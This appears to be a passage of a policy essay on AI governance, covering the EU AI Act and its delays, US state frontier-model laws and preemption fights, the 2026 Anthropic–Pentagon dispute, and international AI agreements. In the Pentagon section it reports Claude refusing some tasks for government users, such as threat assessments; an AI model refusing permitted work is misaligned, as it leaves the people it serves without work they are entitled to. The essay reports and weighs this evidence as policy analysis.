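The EU treats the Act's two purposes as compatible. Under Article 1, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act is meant to promote trustworthy AI in a single European market while protecting health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Act therefore bans some uses, however profitable they might be. The bans listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

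Most Charter rights protect everyone the law covers, including foreigners. A Canadian applying for a job in Paris has the same protection from a manipulative AI system as a French applicant. The American order of June 2026 distinguished between people by citizenship, so the European approach is closer to a universal value in this respect.

But the Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* quotes it. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as public agencies. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells a system to civilian customers must still comply with the Act if it also sells the system to an army. The Act also applies if police use a military system for ordinary law enforcement.

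EU lawmakers justified the exclusion partly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that public international law already governs military conduct, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*. This is a reason for a different institution to write the rules, but it does not show that people have weaker rights when an intelligence service analyses their faces than when an employer does.

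*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on Verfassungsblog, finds that the Act's national security exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law. In a 2020 case on telephone and internet records, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state can't put a measure outside EU law merely by giving national security as its purpose. The analysis adds that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. An agency watching a violent group may be protecting both.

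The Act's national security exclusion leaves its protection weakest against the bodies with the greatest powers of surveillance and force, although other laws still protect people from their security services. Europe's claim to put rights before interests holds for companies and most public offices, but each member state keeps the final say where its own security is at stake.

### The Omnibus: simplification or retreat?

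In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act before it had taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit checks, education and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also gave companies that had already released tools for generating text or images four more months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

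The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were behind schedule, as were the national authorities meant to check compliance. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the old dates would needlessly raise costs, especially for small companies. They also wanted to make European firms more competitive. Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president who wrote an influential report on Europe's economy, had called in September 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

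In November 2025, 127 civil society groups called the wider package of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The delay will also have effects after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. A hiring tool first sold in 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules for years, although the original timetable would have covered it from the start. This exemption gives companies legal certainty but denies rejected job applicants a protection that lawmakers had promised them.

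There was a good case for some delay, because small firms can't follow an unfinished standard. But officials and standards bodies caused much of the problem, and the people subject to the systems bear the consequences. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, since lawmakers chose fixed dates, but the old dates were also fixed.

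The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Since 2 December 2026, it has also banned marketing or using AI in the EU to create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Breaches can cost up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). EU lawmakers moved quickly where the harm was plain and the victims easy to identify, even while they were simplifying the rest of the rules.

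### Lighter laws in US states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires large developers to disclose their own safety plans. A developer must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act became similar after the governor negotiated amendments, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

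| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for the main duties | $500 million |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
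| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The state laws cover fewer companies than the European law. The largest published Chinese models exceed the European training threshold but not the American one of 10^26 operations, and a small laboratory that exceeds the American threshold can avoid the main duties until its revenue grows. This spares new entrants, but their models can be as dangerous as those of larger companies.

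California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about 26 minutes, so it is hardly a deterrent. The same developer would take 11 days to earn the European maximum. Publication may matter more than the fine, because it lets investors, journalists and courts compare what a company promised with what it did. SB 53 did not prevent the incidents of 2026, and it was not designed to approve or stop a particular test.

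### Federal attempts to override the states

Technology companies want a single national rule and have tried several ways to get one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state law.

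Congress does have that power. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for openness about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their rules on companies that use AI and on matters such as child protection. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won Congress, Trahan proposed making the federal law a "floor" instead, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

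By early December no statute had overridden the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text of Trahan's revision was still unpublished.

The industry's best argument is that 50 sets of rules can contradict each other. For example, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said at a panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, replied that he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but objected to blocking state action for three years because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026).

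The laws on frontier models don't conflict in the way Schruers describes, because a developer can follow the strictest rule everywhere. For example, a developer that reports every serious incident within 24 hours meets both California's deadlines and New York's. This is convenient for the company, but it lets one state set policy for the whole country. That would continue under a federal law that set only minimum requirements, whereas a federal law that barred states from going further would return the choice to Congress.

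CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It covers state AI laws of every kind, of which CCIA counted 131 in 2025 alone, so it does not measure the cost of SB 53 or RAISE.

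### Does regulation stifle innovation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

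The loss is so large because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If one new app in a thousand becomes a hit, 100,000 missing launches mean 100 missing hits. But because the store serves the whole world and the law changed for everyone at about the same time, the study relies heavily on comparing conditions before and after, and other changes to the store could have affected the result. The study also doesn't put a value on the privacy that users gained. Some of the apps that left may have survived only by exploiting personal data.

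These findings fit the AI Act's high-risk rules better than its rules for frontier models. A hiring tool may come from a company of ten people that, like an app developer, has to spend a large share of its budget on compliance. If such companies give up, Europe may lose products that nobody has thought of yet. This is a reasonable argument for the Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules.

A frontier developer already tests its models, employs lawyers and spends heavily on each training run. A compliance team of 50 people at €200,000 each would cost €10 million a year, or 0.05 percent of a €20 billion turnover. Frontier developers are also too few for the Play Store's logic of many small bets to apply. But losing even one of them could reduce competition considerably, and no statistical study could reliably identify the cause. Keeping a model out of Europe also affects the thousands of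 businesses there that might have built on it.

Some products have reached Europe late, but mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and most European iPhone users didn't get them until April 2025. Meta paused its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 after privacy regulators objected to its use of personal posts for training. European users lost Fable in June 2026 because the US government ordered it. A late launch in Europe is therefore weak evidence against the AI Act, though these cases don't show that the Act is harmless, since a company may quietly drop a plan.

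Estimates of the AI Act's cost have varied with their assumptions. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's figures, objected that this estimate applied the cost of high-risk systems to AI in general. Both estimates predate the final Act and its duties for general-purpose models, so they don't establish what the Act costs frontier developers.

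Europe was also behind before the Act could have had much effect. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from US institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The Act's duties for such models began in August 2025. Fear of future rules might have discouraged some investors earlier, but Europe also has less venture capital and a more divided market. The leading American laboratories kept releasing models rapidly in the first year of California's SB 53. This light law has not visibly slowed invention there, though that isn't evidence of what a heavier one would do.

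### Do European rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may follow them everywhere if that costs less than maintaining two versions of a product. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already comply.

Frontier models meet some of these conditions. A developer trains a model once, so a safety test done to meet EU rules also informs a release in Brazil, and stronger protection of the weights helps everyone. Developers can vary access by country much more easily. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, and Apple could switch features on country by country. Rules about how developers build a model are therefore more likely to spread than rules about what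 users may do with it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, singles out high-impact uses and very large models, as Europe's AI Act does. Colorado's 2024 law was the closest American equivalent to Europe's high-risk rules, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker version based on notices to consumers. Europe had by then proposed to delay its own high-risk rules.

A rule does not become a universal value because every large company follows it. A laboratory in San Francisco may write a risk report because it fears a fine, and a user in Nairobi may benefit without having had a vote in any EU institution. Amartya Sen's test is whether people elsewhere have reason to value the protection. Many probably do, whether or not companies outside Europe obey the rule, since a person in Kenya has as much reason as one in Germany to object to a secret score that decides who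 gets a loan.

The EU has not fully acted on that argument. The Act's bans cover only systems that are marketed or used in the EU, or whose results are used there. A European company could still build a social-scoring system solely for a foreign government. Amnesty International criticised this gap when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023.

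## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a company's limits against a state's demands

The EU's AI Act does not cover military AI. In the United States, Anthropic's contract terms set two limits on the military's use of Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and when Anthropic refused, the department banned Claude as a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws.

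### What the contract allowed

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

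Military users had more freedom than the public. They could analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of it and carry out offensive cyber operations. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, adds weapons development. The terms always prohibited the two disputed uses, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce this. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change a model or shut it down after delivery.

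In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. In his memo, quoted in the forum essay *When the court said Orwellian*, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not reliably do what people intend.

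### Ultimatum and ban

A military operation overseas added to the distrust. Press accounts included in Anthropic's court filings identify it as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState. The Pentagon says an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the operation while talking to a software supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, but officials had begun to doubt that they could rely on Claude.

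On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the threats contradicted each other, because they meant treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

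On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

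### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that each leads to a different court. An older law for defence systems covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them, and a company can challenge a designation under it in an ordinary district court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on 9 March.

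| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Suspends Trump's and Hegseth's bans and the designation under the older law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on most claims and strikes down the designation under the older law |
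| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government gave up that theory in court, because the evidence showed that Anthropic has no access to a model after delivering it. It argued instead that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the company did not meet the older law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

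In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure under a broader law, and Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he held that the statute concerns a supplier's conduct, not its motives. He rejected the free-speech claim because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on its opinions.

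Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that, under the law, a supplier that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly does not create a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In the statute, "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, which suggests that it means another hostile act. The majority can answer that in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "adversary", which suggests that it wanted the law to apply more widely.

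The evidence that Claude was unreliable for soldiers is mixed. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article favourable to the Pentagon, cites refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Lin examined a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it and may find unwanted refusals then, though no test can cover every situation.

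Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while other agencies may use the model. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full D.C. Circuit. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

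### Who should decide how a nation defends itself?

The government builds its case on the fact that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the rules on surveillance and weapons, but neither can replace Anthropic's management. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, that "Military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise officials and decline their business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier selling a mission-critical tool while keeping control over some lawful uses of it.

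The limits also raise practical problems. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. An officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Even without an emergency, investigators and Anthropic might disagree about what the limits cover, such as whether searching a whole city's phone records for one foreign agent is mass surveillance.

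These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the change. The same reasons do little to justify Hegseth's post of 27 February, under which a company that sells boots to the army couldn't use Claude for its accounts. The D.C. Circuit did not have to justify that wider boycott, because it was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

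Anthropic's case starts from the ordinary freedom to refuse work. A company that makes a product also knows more than most buyers about how it fails. Amodei argues that "lawful" is too weak a standard when lawmakers wrote the law before the technology existed. For example, the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of these records, so this gap in the law did limited harm. But AI can combine them into a picture of each person's life, automatically and for the whole population.

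Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the Pentagon would have given up little except the principle by accepting the two limits. But Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance. Analyzing purchased records is legal, so a clause that allows every lawful use would allow it, but Amodei counts it as surveillance.

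The government can answer that Anthropic should take the problem to Congress. The House passed a bill against such purchases in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Until Congress acts, the decision falls to unelected people, either a supplier that sets a limit or, if none does, Pentagon officials.

### Moral principle and doubts about reliability

Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that would grow stronger with better models because they would make surveillance more effective. He said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models are not reliable enough. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and says it did not accept.

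Even a small error rate in targeting can lead to many strikes on civilians when military targets are rare. Suppose a system watches 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and classifies 99 percent of each group correctly. It would identify 99 military vehicles correctly, but would also mistake 99 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles for military ones. If it struck every vehicle it identified as military, half of its strikes would hit civilian vehicles. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about one strike in eleven still would. A person who checks each target can catch many of these mistakes, but fully autonomous weapons operate without that check.

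The two kinds of reason overlap somewhat. In emails to Michael, Amodei also raised a reliability problem with surveillance, which is that Claude might gather more about Americans than the user intended. He thinks autonomous weapons need oversight that does not yet exist and that better accuracy alone would not provide. Still, the distinction affects how long each limit should last, because test results could in time settle much of the disagreement about weapons but cannot settle whether a government ought to compile a file on every citizen.

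The Pentagon is in a stronger position on the first question than on the second. It has long experience of testing weapons and might reasonably trust its own trials over a supplier's doubts. On surveillance, its officials have no special expertise and have an interest in the answer.

### Whom the limits protected

The surveillance limit protected only Americans. Anthropic did not object to surveillance of people in Germany or Kenya, and Amodei wrote that the company supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". US law protects foreigners abroad from American intelligence agencies far less than it protects citizens, so restricting these missions to lawful ones does little to protect them. His argument about AI and scattered data also applies to foreigners, because a Kenyan's location history reveals as much as an American's.

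Domestic surveillance may deserve the strictest rule. A government can arrest its own people, cut off their benefits and tamper with their elections, so surveillance at home threatens democracy in a way that spying abroad usually doesn't. States also need foreign intelligence to see attacks coming. But neither reason explains why Anthropic should set no limit on mass surveillance of foreigners, especially as human-rights treaties don't reserve privacy for citizens.

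The weapons limit protected foreigners as well as Americans. American forces fight mostly abroad, so foreign civilians would be the most likely victims of an unreliable weapon. But Amodei defended the limit mainly as protection for "America's warfighters and civilians", and he supports partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. The limit was also temporary, unlike Anthropic's other limit, which the company based on principle but applied only within the United States.

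This fits Amodei's view that AI should help democracies defeat autocratic rivals. He says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic was defending a view of what American democracy requires, which is not quite the same as a universal value.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses for classified work in February 2026. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it reportedly agreed to any lawful government use on classified networks. The agreement reportedly describes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight as unintended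 uses but gives Google no veto.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it shared Anthropic's concerns, and it kept control of its safety filters by running the models on its own cloud systems. The contract barred OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction adds little, because the Pentagon writes the policy and can change it. In an internal post that leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the post's tone.

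A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased data. On paper, this is close to the limit the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic, which also protected only Americans. One explanation for the different treatment is that officials objected less to the limit than to a supplier arguing with them in public, which is roughly what Lin found. Another is that OpenAI's wording left the Pentagon more room to decide what counts as deliberate.

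### What the dispute changed

Federal agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, dropped Claude within days of Trump's post. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full ban stood. Lin's injunction stopped most of the ban after a month, so the actual loss was probably much smaller.

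In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation after weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Trade groups for government contractors feared that their members might face similar treatment without any prior finding. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain its business.

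The September ruling may discourage other suppliers from setting limits. Anthropic argues in its petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That is somewhat overstated, because the Pentagon must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But courts defer heavily to such findings, and a small supplier may give up its limits rather than pay for a lawsuit.

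On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Congressional Research Service quotes its instruction to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals". Systems must be reliable, steerable and controllable, and must comply with laws, government policies and guidance. The Service's summary does not link the memorandum to Anthropic, so the memorandum should not be treated as a result of the dispute. Its standard is still close to Hegseth's, because the government sets the policies and guidance and the standard does not mention a supplier's own limits. The reliability requirement also supports Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons.

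The memorandum is hard to reconcile with the ban, because a department that excludes Claude goes without some of the most advanced models. The exclusion was already incomplete. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Claude Mythos in April.

### When the state that contains AI also uses it

The NSA also decides which new models are dangerous enough to require government review before release. Because the agency breaks into foreign networks, it would have a reason to keep a valuable security flaw secret for its own use if it learned through this work that a model had found one. Reviewers without hacking operations would not face that temptation, but they would also know less about hacking.

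In February the administration punished Anthropic for limits it thought too strict, and in June it took Claude Fable 5 offline over a safeguard it thought too weak. Whether or not the June order was partly retaliation, a government that wants to use a capability freely and keep it from others will object to both, because Anthropic's contract limited the government itself and weak filters let outsiders use a dangerous ability.

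Katsas's reading of "manipulate" makes this harder to resolve because it also covers training Claude to refuse help with biological weapons, which Anthropic does. The Pentagon has not objected to that safeguard, but a developer that wants military contracts now has to consider whether a refusal that protects the public could one day be treated as a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic kept its two limits, but they restrained the Pentagon very little once it could turn to other suppliers. Even if Anthropic had remained a supplier, it could not have seen whether soldiers and analysts respected the limits. A law against buying Americans' data without a warrant would apply to the Pentagon whichever model it used, and courts could enforce it. Such a law would probably leave foreigners as exposed as Anthropic's contract did, and they cannot vote for members of the Congress that would write it.

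## International principles, national exceptions and US–China talks

US law and Anthropic's contract both left foreigners exposed to American surveillance. An international agreement could protect people regardless of nationality, and governments have adopted several on AI since 2021. The governments agree on more than their rivalry suggests, but most of their commitments are voluntary, and several texts exclude military or intelligence work.

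### What governments have agreed to

The broadest prohibitions come from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. They agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. These principles protect citizens and foreigners alike, but members apply them "on a voluntary basis". China joined the consensus while running one of the world's largest surveillance systems. The United States, which had left UNESCO by then, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

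In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the drafting of the first, in March, and China led the second, in July. A Project Syndicate article attributes the Chinese effort to a wish "not to be outdone by the US", though each country supported the other's text. The American resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution is mainly about helping poorer countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. It also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing can quote against American chip controls. Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only non-military AI.

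The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, went further with a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, requires the states that ratify it to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day, but signing alone does not bind a state to these duties. China has not signed.

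The convention exempts national defence entirely. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Because of this condition, older human rights treaties still apply to intelligence services. But the people they watch lose the protections the convention would have added, such as records detailed enough to contest an AI system's decision.

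China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan's principles include serving people, respecting national sovereignty, keeping AI safe and controllable, and sharing its benefits fairly. The plan also supports a central role for the UN and more help for developing countries. The American plan promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

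| Text | Legal force | Main commitment | Security and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Voluntary | No social scoring or mass surveillance | No general exclusion |
| US-led UN resolution, 2024 | Voluntary | Stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law | Military use excluded |
| China-led UN resolution, 2024 | Voluntary | Help developing countries build AI capacity | Military use excluded |
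| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding once ratified | Respect rights and provide remedies | Defence excluded, national security optional |
| China's Action Plan, 2025 | A proposal | Safety, sovereignty and shared development | No specific rule |

The ban on mass surveillance is in a text that nobody can enforce, while the binding treaty lets each state exempt the agencies most likely to carry it out. This is probably no coincidence, since governments can accept strict principles more easily when no court will apply them.

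### Three meanings of "human-centred"

Nearly every government now says that it wants human-centred AI, but the phrase has at least three meanings.

In the UNESCO text, "human-centred" refers mainly to the dignity and rights of each person. A surveillance programme can violate those rights even if it reduces crime. Chinese documents usually use the term "people-centred". China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 defines the aim as the well-being of humanity, with social security and respect for humanity's rights and interests as conditions. Because this wording treats people largely as a group, an official could defend the same surveillance programme as making society safer. A third meaning of human-centred AI is AI that people control. An AI system that identifies protesters for arrest meets this definition if an officer approves every arrest, although the protesters would be unlikely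 to call it human-centred.

The term "sovereignty" is just as flexible. Under the 2023 initiative, companies that provide AI abroad should strictly obey local law. A small country might welcome that as protection against foreign companies that ignore its courts, but for a dissident in a heavily censored country, it means foreign chatbots have to censor too.

Some of the agreement is real, however. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages and found considerable overlap in concerns about transparency and the reliability of AI systems. Governments can cooperate on these largely technical problems without first agreeing about individual rights. The study covers only what governments and companies write, which may differ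 from what they do.

### Who signed in Paris and New Delhi

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while Britain found the statement too vague about global governance and national security. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, took Vance's remarks as a sign that Washington might move away from agreements among many countries.

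A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. But Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the summit that the administration still totally rejected global governance of AI. He could support the declaration because it offered voluntary cooperation and created no duties. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how much countries have agreed to do.

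Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly created two standing bodies in August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 experts, who do not represent their governments, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The American delegate said the panel went beyond the UN's competence.

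Neither the panel nor the dialogue can contain AI directly. The panel must produce a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks that is useful to policymakers but doesn't tell them what to do. The dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs. A shared account of the evidence could still matter, because a state's willingness to restrain itself depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. Governments without a testing institute also have few other sources of advice. But the panel depends on the companies and states that have the best information, and the state with the most information voted against the panel.

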